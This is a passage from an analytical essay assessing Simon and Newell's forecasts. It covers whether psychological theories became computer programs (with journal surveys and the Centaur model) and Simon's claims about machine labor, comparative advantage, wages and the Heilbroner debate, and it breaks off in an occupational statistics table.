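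*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, is harder to classify because it describes behavior as the execution of plans, much like computer programs, but does so in prose. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Simon and Newell still found the book so close to their own work that they accused the three writers of stealing their ideas and getting them wrong. After making that accusation, Simon and Newell could hardly have refused to count the book toward the forecast.

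If it counts, so might any verbal theory in which people encode, store, search for and retrieve information. A psychologist could hold such a theory without ever having written a program. Simon and Newell warned that a reader who meets the word "search" may imagine a little man inside the head who does the searching, which would explain nothing. Ohlsson observes that many psychologists now use "problem space" to mean little more than "context".

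A fair test of a verbal theory is whether a programmer could write the program from it without inventing the part that explains the behavior. Feigenbaum and Simon's three assumptions about learning lists pass easily. The statement that people "process" a list before they remember it fails, although it uses the same vocabulary. A strict reading of the forecast should include only those verbal theories that pass this test, while a lenient one can include any theory that describes thinking as information processing.

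## How much of psychology came to use programs as theories

Simon and Newell forecast that by November 1967 most theories in psychology would be programs, or statements about programs. By then, they and their students had written several programs that were clearly theories of thinking. Whether these came close to "most" depends on how many other theories psychologists held and which of them one counts.

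### What "most" refers to

The forecast refers to "theories in psychology" in general, and psychology in 1957 included the study of personality, attitudes, child development and mental illness as well as thinking. Simon and Newell may have had mainly thinking in mind, since the speech was about problem solving, but they published the broader word. A strict reading therefore covers all of psychology, while a lenient one covers only the study of cognition (perception, memory, language and reasoning).

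The answer also depends on which forms of theory count. A strict reader would count only programs and verbal theories precise enough to program, while a lenient reader would count any theory stated in information-processing terms.

Nobody keeps a register of psychological theories, so researchers who want numbers count journal articles, most of which contain no theory of their own. For *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) reviewed 2,225 articles from one leading journal. Only 24 percent named a specific theory, and about 11 percent claimed to test a prediction derived from one. If one article in ten contains a model, the other nine may rest on nine rival theories or on none, so a low share of articles is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks.

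### Psychology at the deadline

There is no count of theories for 1967, but the vocabulary of the journals gives some idea of the balance. Spear (2007), in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties*, searched the refereed articles in PsycINFO, a large database of psychological literature, at five-year intervals from 1950 to 2005. The share with a keyword beginning "cognit" rose fastest between 1965 and 1980, so the steep rise had only just begun at the 1967 deadline. Keywords for behaviorism, which explains behavior by reward and conditioning and avoids talk of mental processes, were still becoming more common then and peaked around 1970.

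Gigerenzer and Goldstein found few papers or symposia on computer simulation in the 1960s annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, even though George Miller, co-author of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, was one of its founders. The Center had its own computer, a PDP-4C, but used it to run experiments. As late as 1969 it conducted no cognitive simulations.

Simon's own department was not much quicker to adopt programs as theories. He told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that from about 1961 he, Newell and a colleague named Green had federal money for computer simulation, meant for everyone at Carnegie who studied cognition. They tried to persuade younger colleagues, including some hired for the purpose, that psychology was moving toward information processing. Most of them "did not become believers", felt pressured, and stayed as close to behaviorism as they dared. The forecast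 had little chance of coming true elsewhere if it had failed at Harvard and in Simon and Newell's own department.

### Whether psychologists were waiting for personal computers

Gigerenzer and Goldstein think the delay occurred because scientists readily accept a tool as a model of the mind only after they have used it themselves. In their other example, psychologists came to accept theories of the mind as an "intuitive statistician" after statistical tests had become routine in their own work, around 1955.

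Few psychologists of the 1960s had that kind of experience with computers. They usually had to go through the staff of a computing center, and those with better access were often frustrated too. In 1965–66, Harvard's PDP ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went on debugging and maintenance. Getting a program to work could take months. On this account, acceptance came when personal computers reached the laboratories in the late 1970s.

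Simon found the explanation convincing and said that personal computers "have made all the difference". In 1979 he had written that perhaps the most important obstacles were psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers and the lack of machines on most campuses. But his memories of Carnegie suggest that there were other obstacles, because most of his colleagues there declined even though they had the funding and two of the world's leading programmers of such models down the hall.

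The dates also fit the explanation poorly. Apple began selling its first two computers in 1976 and 1977, when the steepest rise in Spear's cognitive keywords was mostly over. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in information-processing psychology at Carnegie probably doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, and much of that period also came before the personal computer. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, cite a study by Engelen of which authors psychologists cited together, which suggests that the cognitive approach had largely displaced behaviorism by the late 1970s.

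Psychologists therefore seem to have adopted the language of information processing before most of them had a computer to themselves. Personal computers explain only the spread of running programs. Simon's own example of this was the connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units resembling nerve cells. He thought they owed much of their popularity to programs that other people could easily take away and run.

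### Simon's verdict in 1994

In the 1994 interview with Stewart, Simon counted the psychology forecast among those that had come true within ten years, though he said "We could quibble about the word most". His evidence was that GPS "is widely accepted as are a number of others".

This does not answer the objection. The forecast gives the number of theories that must be programs only as "most", and GPS is one theory. Every psychologist in 1967 could have accepted GPS as an account of problem solving and still held ordinary verbal theories about everything else. GPS was not secure even as an account of problem solving, since by 1970 Simon and Newell themselves regarded its main method as a special case.

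Simon had recalled the theorem and music forecasts in forms that were easier to fulfill than the originals, but he recalled the psychology forecast in a harder form. He told Stewart he had predicted that most psychological theories would take the form of programs, and left out the clause about qualitative statements. He thus claimed success for the version of the forecast with the least evidence.

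His verdict is also hard to reconcile with his other statements. In 1979 he wrote about what had impeded the spread of the new ideas, and he later agreed with Gigerenzer and Goldstein that psychologists had been slow to take up the computer. If they were slow, most of their theories can't have been programs by 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein say the forecast was not fulfilled.

The most charitable interpretation is that Simon was thinking of theories of problem solving. Few of his rivals in that field had specified a mechanism, so programs may well have made up a majority of the theories that specified one, but problem solving was only one of dozens of specialties in psychology.

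### Counts of models in the journals

The most useful counts come from Christian Schunn, Kevin Crowley and Takeshi Okada, who read articles instead of searching for keywords. In *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society* (1998), they coded 221 articles from the journal *Cognitive Science*, published in 1977–81, 1984–88 and 1991–95. They counted an article as containing a simulation only if it described a running computer model, or a mathematical model that produced detailed predictions. They excluded purely verbal models and flow diagrams. Their coders agreed more than 90 percent of the time.

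In a later chapter, Schunn, Crowley and Okada give the overall proportions for articles in *Cognitive Science*. A quarter of the articles presented only simulations, and another sixth combined a simulation with experimental data, so about 42 percent included a model. For 1996 and 1997 they used finer categories. By then 34 percent of articles presented a running simulation alone and 17 percent combined one with another method, nearly always an experiment, so a bare majority included a model.

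*Cognitive Science* was a favorable place to look for programs, however. Its founders came mostly from artificial intelligence and psychology, and many of its contributors were computer scientists who might have written programs anyway. To study ordinary cognitive psychologists, Schunn and colleagues also coded 1995 issues of *Cognitive Psychology* and issues from mid-1995 to early 1996 of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition*. They found "fairly few simulations in mainstream cognitive psychology". *Cognition* had few as well. So almost thirty years after the deadline, only a minority of articles had running models, even among those by cognitive psychologists.

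Newer figures are rougher. Abburu and Mukherjee took the first five keywords of each article published from 2012 to 2022 in several journals and one conference series. "Computational modelling" was among the ten most frequent keywords in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* combined, and second to decision making at the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference. It did not make the top ten for two general journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. The tenth most frequent keyword in those two journals appeared 79 times in 3,410 articles, so "computational modelling" appeared at most 79 times.

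| Survey | Where and when | What counted | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schunn and colleagues | *Cognitive Science*, 1977–95 | Running or mathematical model | About 42% |
| Schunn and colleagues | *Cognitive Science*, 1996–97 | Running simulation | 51% |
| Abburu and Mukherjee | Cognitive science journals and conference, 2012–22 | Keyword "computational modelling" | Just under 4% |
| Abburu and Mukherjee | Two general psychology journals, 2012–22 | The same keyword | At most 2.3% |
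| Spear | All refereed articles in PsycINFO, 2005 | Keyword beginning "cognit" | 13.2% |

The keyword figures are useful for comparing one group of journals with another, but they are far too low as estimates of how common models are. Authors choose only a handful of keywords, usually to describe the topic, so an article on memory may contain a detailed model without listing it as a keyword. The drop from 51 percent to under 4 percent therefore does not mean that researchers stopped building models.

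Spear's figure leaves out articles on memory that don't use the word "cognitive", and it includes articles on cognitive therapy, which treats depression by correcting a patient's distorted beliefs. Cognitive therapy relies on a theory about thoughts, but hardly anyone would call that theory a description of a program.

### Social, clinical and personality psychology

Under the strict reading, the forecast's success depends mostly on fields that Simon and Newell never worked in. According to Spear, cognitive psychology accounted for only 3 or 4 percent of American doctorates in psychology between 1983 and 2004, while clinical and counseling psychology accounted for about half or more. These percentages exaggerate the imbalance among theories, because many clinicians treat patients and never propose a theory. Still, cognition is a small part of psychology, so programs could dominate theories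 of cognition without coming near a majority of all psychological theories.

The other fields did not simply borrow their theories from cognitive psychology either. Spear looked at which journals the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* cited most in 2004. The two highest-ranked cognitive journals came 16th and 17th and together received 100 of 8,008 citations, or 1.2 percent. Among the 25 journals that a leading clinical journal cited most, he found two devoted to behavior therapy and none to cognitive psychology. Researchers can use an idea without citing the journal it came from, so cognitive psychology's influence was probably larger than its share of citations, but it was not overwhelming.

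The best-known theory in personality research, the Big Five, holds that people's answers to questionnaires vary mainly along five dimensions, including extraversion and conscientiousness. It describes how people differ but does not specify any steps that lead from a situation to an action, so it cannot be run as a program.

Social psychologists have more theories about processes, usually stated in words. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, also from 1957, holds that people who notice a conflict between two of their beliefs feel uncomfortable and change something to reduce the discomfort. Someone writing this as a program would have to decide how much conflict is uncomfortable and which belief the person changes. Those decisions would supply most of the explanation, so this verbal theory does not count under the strict reading.

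Programs reached clinical psychology early. In the 1994 interview Simon mentioned PARRY, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's simulation of a paranoid patient. Some items in the program's memory carried symbols that aroused fear or anger, and the simulated patient grew hostile or refused to talk when a conversation touched on them. Simon conceded that simulations of emotion had been much cruder than simulations of problem solving.

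Calls for more work of this kind have multiplied since the replication crisis, in which many published results did not recur when psychologists repeated the experiments. In *The PsychoModels Database*, Nak, Volz and colleagues (2025) argue that a verbal theory leaves so much unsaid that its supporters can explain away almost any result. They write that mathematical and cognitive psychologists have long used formal models, but that theories in psychology are usually verbal and modeling is not an established practice in the field at large. They built an online collection of models to encourage more psychologists to use modeling.

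One entry in the collection is a model of panic disorder by Donald Robinaugh and others, which turns existing clinical theories into differential equations. Its variables include arousal, perceived threat, avoidance and escape. A person who notices a racing heart may take it as a sign of danger, which raises arousal further. A clinician can describe this loop in words, but the equations also show when it dies down and when it grows into an attack. Simon and Newell had this sort of theory in mind, but it is still unusual in the field.

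*An Automata-Based Method to Formalize Psychological Theories*, also from 2025, applies a similar treatment to Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's theory of stress, in which people judge whether an event threatens them and whether they can cope with it. An automaton is a list of states with a rule giving the next state for each input, which makes it one of the simplest kinds of program. The paper reports that few psychologists know the classical models of computation and that almost no existing methods of formalizing theories use automata. *On the Practical Uses of Mathematical Theory for Attitude Research* (2025) describes formal modeling as "of limited repute" and says that appeals for it are aimed mainly at social and clinical psychologists.

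A broader sample also suggests that psychologists seldom use simulations, so the evidence doesn't come only from people who campaign for the method and have some reason to exaggerate its neglect. Beller and Bender (2017), in *Theory, the Final Frontier*, searched the titles, keywords and abstracts of 2,046 articles from a large online psychology journal. They found some form of the word "theory", in the sense they wanted, in 19.2 percent of the articles, while references to simulations were rare.

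### Neural networks and Centaur

Many recent programs in psychology are neural networks. Simon had doubts about them and referred to the connectionists with the aside "whatever I think of their prospects". But the 1957 wording does not exclude neural networks, because a network on a digital computer is a computer program, and the forecast did not require programs to search heuristically or to consist of rules that a person can read. If a psychologist uses a network to explain how children learn the past tense, the explanation takes the form of a program.

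Centaur is a harder case. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices, and rewrote them as plain text. Each transcript contained the instructions, what the participant saw, and every choice the participant made. They then took Llama, a language model that Meta had trained on general text, and trained it further to predict the choices.

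They tested the result on participants whose data they had held back. The score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Average of −ln *p* | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

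Centaur beat the specialized models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, changed the task's structure, or used a kind of problem that was not in the training data.

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition, which had been Newell's goal for Soar. One of Newell's demands was that a single model cover a great variety of tasks, and Centaur meets it better than any earlier program. But this constrains Centaur less than Newell intended, because Centaur starts with 70 billion parameters and could learn each kind of experiment more or less separately.

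Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues objected that Centaur predicts people's choices but doesn't work the way people do. In one of their tests it recalled a list of 256 digits, whereas most people can hold about seven in mind. A theory of human memory that allowed for 256 digits would be badly wrong, even if it predicted choices well in other experiments.

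Simon and Newell would probably have sided with Bowers, since they too wanted a program to match a person's steps as well as the answers. Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks requires more than memorized answers, as a defender could fairly reply, but it shows only that the model has picked up regularities in human behavior. Nobody can yet tell from its 70 billion parameters what those regularities are.

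Binz and colleagues also showed how such a model might lead to a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues used a second language model to generate a strategy that the participants might be following, and turned it into a formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not, and used them to revise the formula. The final version predicted the choices about as well as Centaur and was short enough to explain in a few words. That formula is a psychological theory in Simon's sense. Centaur is better described as the instrument that helped to find it, and counting it as a theory would add only one to the total.

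### A verdict for each way of counting

| Theories considered | What counts as taking the form of a program | November 1967 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of psychology | Running programs only | False | False |
| All of psychology | Also verbal theories precise enough to program | False | False |
| All of psychology | Any theory in information-processing terms | False | Probably false |
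| Cognition only | Running programs only | False | Probably false |
| Cognition only | Also verbal theories precise enough to program | Probably false | Uncertain |
| Cognition only | Any theory in information-processing terms | Probably false | True since about the late 1970s |

The forecast has still not come true on the strict reading in the second row, because verbal theory continues to dominate the largest fields, as even advocates of formal models acknowledge. To assess the fifth row, a researcher would have to ask programmers to implement a sample of verbal theories of cognition, which no survey here did.

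The last row gives the lenient reading, which requires conceding that "psychology" meant the study of cognition and that a theory can count even if no one can program it. On that reading, the forecast came true about ten years after its deadline. Simon and Newell were right about where the study of cognition was heading, and they saw it when most psychologists were still behaviorists.

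## What Simon claimed about machine labor in 1960 and 1965

Simon made the fifth forecast, that machines would be capable of any work a man can do, while arguing that people would still have jobs. Quoted alone, the forecast seems to mean that machines would replace everyone. In both 1960 essays, and in the 1965 book that reprinted them, Simon distinguished what machines would be able to do from what employers would use them for.

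### Capability and use

The sociologist Daniel Bell, a member of President Johnson's commission on automation, recommended the book in The New York Review of Books in November 1965. He reported that Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. Simon's radical claims about technology were several forecasts with different dates. The twenty-year forecast comes from "The New Science of Management Decision", and Langlois quotes the others from "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?"

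| What machines would be able to do | Simon's timing | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the brain's problem solving and information handling | Surprising if not "within the next decade" | 1970 |
| Do any work a man can do | Within twenty years | 1980 |
| Perform any human function in an organization | "much less than twenty-five years" | Well before 1985 |
| Replace the eyes, hands and legs | "much further" off | None given |

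The last row has no date, but the second row implies one. A bricklayer needs eyes and hands, so machines could not do "any work" by 1980 unless they could also see and handle objects. Simon therefore allowed at most ten years between a machine that could think like a person and one that could also see, grasp and walk like one.

The conservative half begins with Simon's remark that a forecast of thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". A RAND paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had already drawn much the same distinction. According to its abstract, as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on what is feasible and more on the economic and other consequences.

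### Bookkeepers and stenographers

Simon thought that comparative advantage would determine how work was divided between people and machines. Under this principle, which economists credit to David Ricardo, work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better in absolute terms. A manager who types faster than the secretary still does better to leave the typing to the secretary and spend the time managing, where the manager's advantage is larger.

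In Simon's example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, so he expected the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees to fall and the number of stenographers to rise. He likewise argued that if computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equally good results, computers will make the investment decisions and executives will handle the grievances.

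Suppose a firm has bookkeeping and dictation that would each take 1,000 hours of human work, and it can use a computer for one hour. If the computer does the bookkeeping, it finishes all of it and leaves people 1,000 hours of work. If it takes dictation, it replaces only 100 hours of human work and leaves 1,900. The firm should use it for bookkeeping, even though it is far faster than people at both jobs.

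The rise in stenographers is in their share of employees, and their number need not change. In a firm of 1,000 people with 100 bookkeepers and 100 stenographers, a computer might take over nine-tenths of the bookkeeping. If the firm dismisses 90 bookkeepers and nobody else, 910 people remain. Bookkeepers fall from 100 per thousand employees to about 11, and stenographers rise from 100 to about 110, though the firm hasn't hired any.

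Bell explained that automation means fewer employees per unit of output, while total employment depends on how much people want to buy. In this example, the firm would need to produce about 10 percent more to employ 1,000 people again after displacing the 90 bookkeepers. Simon's forecast of no mass unemployment therefore depended on growing demand as well as comparative advantage.

### When the argument fails

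Comparative advantage guarantees that people will be relatively better at something. It does not guarantee that anyone will pay them enough to live on.

The firm could do all its work with eleven hours of computer time, one for the bookkeeping and ten for the dictation, but whether it does so depends on the price of that time. The table compares an assumed wage of $2 an hour with the cost of the computer time needed to do what a person does in an hour.

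| Rent of the computer per hour | An hour's bookkeeping | An hour's dictation | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3.00 | $30.00 | People do both jobs |
| $300 | $0.30 | $3.00 | Computer keeps the books, people take dictation |
| $50 | $0.05 | $0.50 | Computer does both jobs |

Simon's example describes the middle row. In the bottom row, the stenographers are still relatively better at dictation than at arithmetic, but they can keep their jobs only by working for 50 cents an hour or less. If a person needs a dollar an hour to survive, the argument fails once the rent drops below $100.

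Computers must also be plentiful before they replace stenographers. If there are only a few, firms will pay up to $2,000 for an hour of computer time to do their bookkeeping, because bookkeepers would charge that much for the same work. No firm would pay that to replace $200 worth of dictation. By Ricardo's principle, the stenographer's job is therefore safe as long as computer time is scarce. But manufacturers can keep building computers as long as it is profitable, whereas a country cannot quickly double its number of workers.

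The replacement of horses by tractors is an obvious warning for human workers. Simon discussed horses in the first chapter of the 1965 book, according to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). Horses are still relatively better at some jobs than at others, but a farmer with a cheap tractor won't pay to feed one. Simon answered that the supply of horses depends on the market, so it soon shrank, whereas the supply of people does not have to. That difference is real, but by itself it doesn't protect wages, which fall if employers want less labor and the number of workers stays the same.

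### Simon's model of wages

Simon also gave a reason why wages would rise. His model has a single good, which people can either consume or save as capital, much as farmers can eat grain or sow it. To produce one unit of the good, a firm uses *a* hours of labor and *b* units of capital. The wage is *w*, the interest rate is *r*, and the good has a price of 1. Competition makes the costs equal the price:

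wa + (1 + r)b = 1

If a new technique costs less than 1 at the present wage, firms that adopt it make a profit and expand. They compete for a fixed number of workers, which raises the wage until the profit is gone. The table gives invented cases, with the wage in units of the good per hour.

| Technique | Hours of labor (a) | Capital (b) | Interest rate (r) | Wage (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.4 | 5% | 5.8 |
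| Saves labor | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5% | 11.6 |
| Saves capital | 0.10 | 0.3 | 5% | 6.85 |
| Saves labor, needs more capital | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5% | 7.4 |
| The same, when capital is scarce | 0.05 | 0.6 | 20% | 5.6 |

Halving the labor needed doubles the wage. Simon concluded that technical progress must raise real wages as long as the interest rate stays constant. He allowed one exception, shown in the last row. A technique that uses much more capital may make capital scarce and raise interest rates sharply, which can leave workers worse off.

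Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning published a more general version of this result in 2019, without knowing of Simon's. The Digitopoly post credits Simon with the central idea. Ben Moll, an economist, commented on the post that the result does not hold in his new project with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, which assumes that the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic, meaning that people supply more capital only if it earns more. This assumption is close to the exception Simon had allowed.

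All the techniques in the table need some labor. But if machines can do any work a man can do, a firm could have a technique that needs none. Suppose this technique turns 0.96 units of capital into one unit of the good. At 5 percent interest it costs slightly more than 1, so nobody uses it, and the machines do none of the work even though they could do all of it. Simon had in mind this difference between what machines can do and what firms use them to do.

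If engineers improve the technique until it needs only 0.5 units of capital, it costs 0.525, and everyone wants capital to invest in it. The interest rate has to rise to 100 percent before the profit disappears. A firm that still employs people using the original technique can then pay them only 2 units an hour, down from 5.8. If the machines improve further, until they need 0.4 units, the wage is zero. So Simon's conclusion about wages is sound for machines that save labor, but it can fail for cheap machines that replace labor completely, and his technological forecast, if it came true, would make such machines possible.

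It would not have to fail immediately, because such machines might remain expensive for a long time. Simon's two forecasts are compatible while the machines are expensive.

### The workforce he expected in 1985

In the lectures, Simon summarized some "armchair analysis" of the jobs people would have in twenty years. Muehlhauser quotes the summary, which contains no numbers. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that requires flexibility in rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving machines, in solving some problems that have no set procedure, and in services that depend on meeting the customer face to face.

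In his essay on the corporation, Simon wrote that designers can make a machine work in a complicated and changing environment either by making it flexible enough to cope or by simplifying the environment. Langlois gives the example of crossing America. The first explorers walked and climbed, but once enough people wanted to go west, railroad companies laid tracks for trains, which could not have crossed the land without them. On this view, people keep the jobs in which the environment is too expensive to simplify.

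Langlois sets out the work Simon expected people to do:

- **Routine work that is not worth automating:** small-scale tasks that need a person's eyes and hands. This would shrink as automation advanced.
- **Maintenance:** repairing machines and preventing breakdowns. Simon expected people to be "somewhat more" involved in maintaining the system and "somewhat less" in its day-to-day operation.
- **Management:** planning and dealing with whatever is not routine. There would be less need for bosses who merely supervise.
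- **Design:** designing products and processes, and, for the most senior managers, organizations.
- **Personal service:** dealing with other people, who are about the least predictable environment there is. Simon added that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

These forecasts are much more cautious than the one about capability. "Somewhat" and "perhaps" allow for almost any size of change, so the forecasts are mainly about its direction. They could also come true without machines becoming capable of every kind of human work. Ordinary office computers and automatic machine tools could push clerks and factory workers toward maintenance, service and sales, even if no machine ever matched an executive.

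Simon expected average family income to be $14,000 a year in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, in the dollars of the time. That doubling over twenty years requires growth of about 3.5 percent a year.

### Two readings of "any work"

Muehlhauser thinks later writers have exaggerated how much Simon claimed in the famous sentence. He argues that, in context, it is not so clear that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage over machines in many areas.

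But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon described computers that take dictation a hundred times faster than stenographers, and he still expected firms to employ stenographers. We therefore can't infer whether he thought machines would be able to do a job from his expectation that people would keep it. He separates the two questions in the passage with the words "Technologically" and "Economically".

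The other essay also supports the plain reading, since its forecast covered every human function in organizations. Simon also called himself a technological radical, which would be odd if he had meant only that machines would do many routine jobs. Gray (1970), who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, likewise took Simon to believe that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, while the economic structure stayed as it was.

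Muehlhauser has a better case if human-level AI means one machine with a person's whole range of abilities. Simon wrote of "machines", so a different special-purpose machine for every job would fulfill his forecast, even if no single machine could both keep accounts and lay bricks. The forecast also covers only work, so it does not require a machine to enjoy a concert or raise a child for love. It is still extraordinary, because the work people do includes scientific research and running a company.

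Simon's views on timing and jobs were an unusual combination, judging by other forecasts of the time that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, with a range of roughly 13 to 30. Good expected such machines to design still better ones, after which people would no longer need to work. Simon's timing was similar, but he drew almost the opposite conclusion about jobs. An Air Force study group was more cautious about the technology, and thought machines alone would not be able to do much thinking "of military significance" until about 1980, Simon's deadline.

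Simon's sentence is therefore best read as a forecast that machines would be able to do every job, perhaps with different machines for different jobs. Quoting it as a prediction of universal unemployment misreads it, and so does excusing it because Simon expected people to go on working.

### Heilbroner's review

The book came out during a public argument about automation. According to *Automation Anxiety* (Akst 2013), American unemployment reached 7 percent in the early 1960s, and many people blamed machines. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a new machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace.

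Bell thought people with such fears confused single industries with the whole economy. He cited a government survey of ten federal agencies where data-processing machines had affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines had displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2 percent of those, or about 32 people, had lost their jobs. Bell attributed this to steady demand for government staff. The survey is good evidence about the computers of the early 1960s, but those computers could do very little of what the employees did.

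The economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed Simon's book in March 1966. He doubted that people could keep finding uses for ever higher incomes. In the passages Akst quotes, he extended Simon's figures to $56,000 in 2025, $112,000 in 2045 and $224,000 a century ahead. He argued that demand must eventually reach a ceiling, "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium", and that further progress could then only reduce the amount of work. Heilbroner described these figures as growth of 3 percent a year, but they double about every twenty years, which requires closer to 3.5 percent, though the error makes little difference to his argument.

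Simon replied in The New York Review of Books on 26 May. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but said they had not displaced them from the labor market as a whole. After fifty years of technical progress at nearly the current pace, unemployment was below 4 percent and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He had great respect for people's ability to find reasonable ways to spend the $112,000 "without vomiting". He thought the problems of his own generation and the next were problems of scarcity, and that worrying about automation distracted people from poverty, population and the bomb.

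Simon returned to the subject in *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, and listed Heilbroner among the "criers of alarm". He wrote that they pictured people eating until they vomited, although people without jobs would not be able to buy the food. The joke has a serious point, since it is hard to expect both a glut and general poverty. Both could occur, though, if most income went to the owners of the machines.

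Simon has the better argument about the ceiling. Heilbroner offered no evidence of where it lay, and people who already have enough to eat can spend more on medicine, education or travel. But Heilbroner made a stronger case, which did not depend on a ceiling, in his rejoinder in the same issue of The New York Review of Books. He wrote that displaced farm and factory workers had moved into services partly because people wanted more services and partly because labor-saving machines had been slow to arrive there. He guessed that machines were about to enter services too and would displace labor there just as effectively. People might then find other services to provide, but if they did not, society would need more public jobs or shorter working lives.

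Simon's fifty years of evidence does not answer this, because workers displaced by machines in those years could move to jobs that machines could not do. He forecast that no such jobs would remain by 1980. He could still appeal to comparative advantage and his wage model, which can apply even if machines can do every job, but both depend on machines remaining expensive enough.

The unemployment rate also doesn't measure how many hours employed people work. Heilbroner took the large drop in the working week between 1860 and 1960 as proof that technology gradually frees people from paid labor, and Simon's figures are compatible with that. Heilbroner saw no urgency either. Writing in 1966, he put the ceiling on demand 50 to 75 years away, between 2016 and 2041.

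## Machine labor at the deadline and in 2026

In 1980, the deadline of Simon's fifth forecast, machines could not do all the work a man can do, nor could they in 1985, the deadline counted from the reissue. They still can't in December 2026, though they can now do far more of it. Simon's forecasts about the jobs people would hold need to be scored separately, because they could come true without machines that capable, and some did.

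### Robots and expert systems in the early 1980s

Simon described the state of the art in a talk to the Carnegie-Mellon Business Club in New York, three years after the first of these deadlines and two years before the second. *Computer intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports that he praised expert systems, programs that combine specialist knowledge with rules for drawing conclusions from it.

One of them, Caduceus, diagnosed illnesses. It formed hypotheses about a patient, requested tests to tell them apart, and ruled some out until it reached a diagnosis. Simon thought a physician with a difficult case would probably find it worth consulting. Chemists were using other programs to find a good series of reactions for making a given molecule. A manufacturer of turbine blades was testing a program that scheduled work by rules of thumb and revised the schedule as orders came in.

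Simon said that such programs made decisions as well as a good human professional. That may have been true, but each program did only one part of one job. Caduceus, for example, could request a test but not carry it out.

Industrial robots were limited in a different way. General Motors, the earliest and largest customer of the robot maker Unimation, first used them for die casting, pouring molten metal into steel dies and removing the red-hot parts. According to The New York Review of Books, robots suited this work because factories did it in batches. A firm that made one-off goods might have to write a new program for each item, while those making millions of identical parts usually did better with a faster machine built only for that part.

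In the 1983 talk Simon said that the revolution in robotics was "still to come" and that people worried about robots shouldn't expect it soon. He said it would arrive when engineers no longer had to prepare a robot's surroundings so carefully, for instance by smoothing the floor. Looking around a room and counting the people in it was still, he said, at or beyond the frontier of research. Robots also needed better hands, which could pick up an egg without breaking it.

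This amounts to an admission that the 1960 forecast had failed, though Staples doesn't mention anyone raising that forecast. A machine that can't reliably see who is in a room can't wait tables there. Simon had forecast what machines could do, not what firms would buy, so the forecast could be defended if capable machines were possible in 1980 but too expensive. He did say that computing had become cheap enough for many of these schemes only in the past five or ten years, but he described machine vision as an unsolved research problem, so no firm could have bought the missing ability at any price.

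The talk is better known for Simon's remark that there were "no discernible limits" to what computers could be programmed to do. Simon gave no deadline in that remark and did not describe existing machines, so it can't show that the forecast came true. Nils Nilsson, a leading researcher at SRI International in California, was similarly confident. In a 1984 essay, "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income", he argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people should welcome this provided they had another source of income. But he was also describing the future, four years after the date by which machines were supposed to be able to do everything.

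### Computers in the office

Simon had expected computers to master thinking first, by about 1970. Klahr and Leavitt reported in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that by the mid-1960s computers had taken over much routine business work, such as preparing payrolls, and had started to handle production scheduling and inventory control. They had hardly affected the jobs of top managers. Heuristic programs, on which Simon had based his hopes, were still mostly confined to universities.

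Klahr and Leavitt expected such programs to spread within a few years. They admitted in a footnote that Simon and Newell had made much the same prediction more than eight years earlier, and took this as a sign of how long progress had been on a plateau.

By December 1985 computers were spreading quickly through offices. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a report for Congress, estimated that about 45 million Americans worked in offices. Offices had previously had little machinery. One common estimate valued an office worker's equipment at about $2,000, much of it for a typewriter, and a factory worker's at $25,000. The new machines stored documents, printed letters and added columns of figures. None could take ordinary dictation, a job at which Simon, in a 1960 example, had supposed computers to be a hundred times faster than stenographers.

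### American occupations from 1960 to 1985

The Labor Department's household survey records the kinds of work Americans do. Its occupational categories changed in 1983, so the fairest comparison is between 1960 and 1980, the earlier of the two deadlines. The figures are percentages of all employed people.

| Occupation | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | 11.4 | 16.1 |
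| Managers | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| Clerical workers | 14.8 | 18.6 |
| Sales workers | 6.4 | 6.3 |
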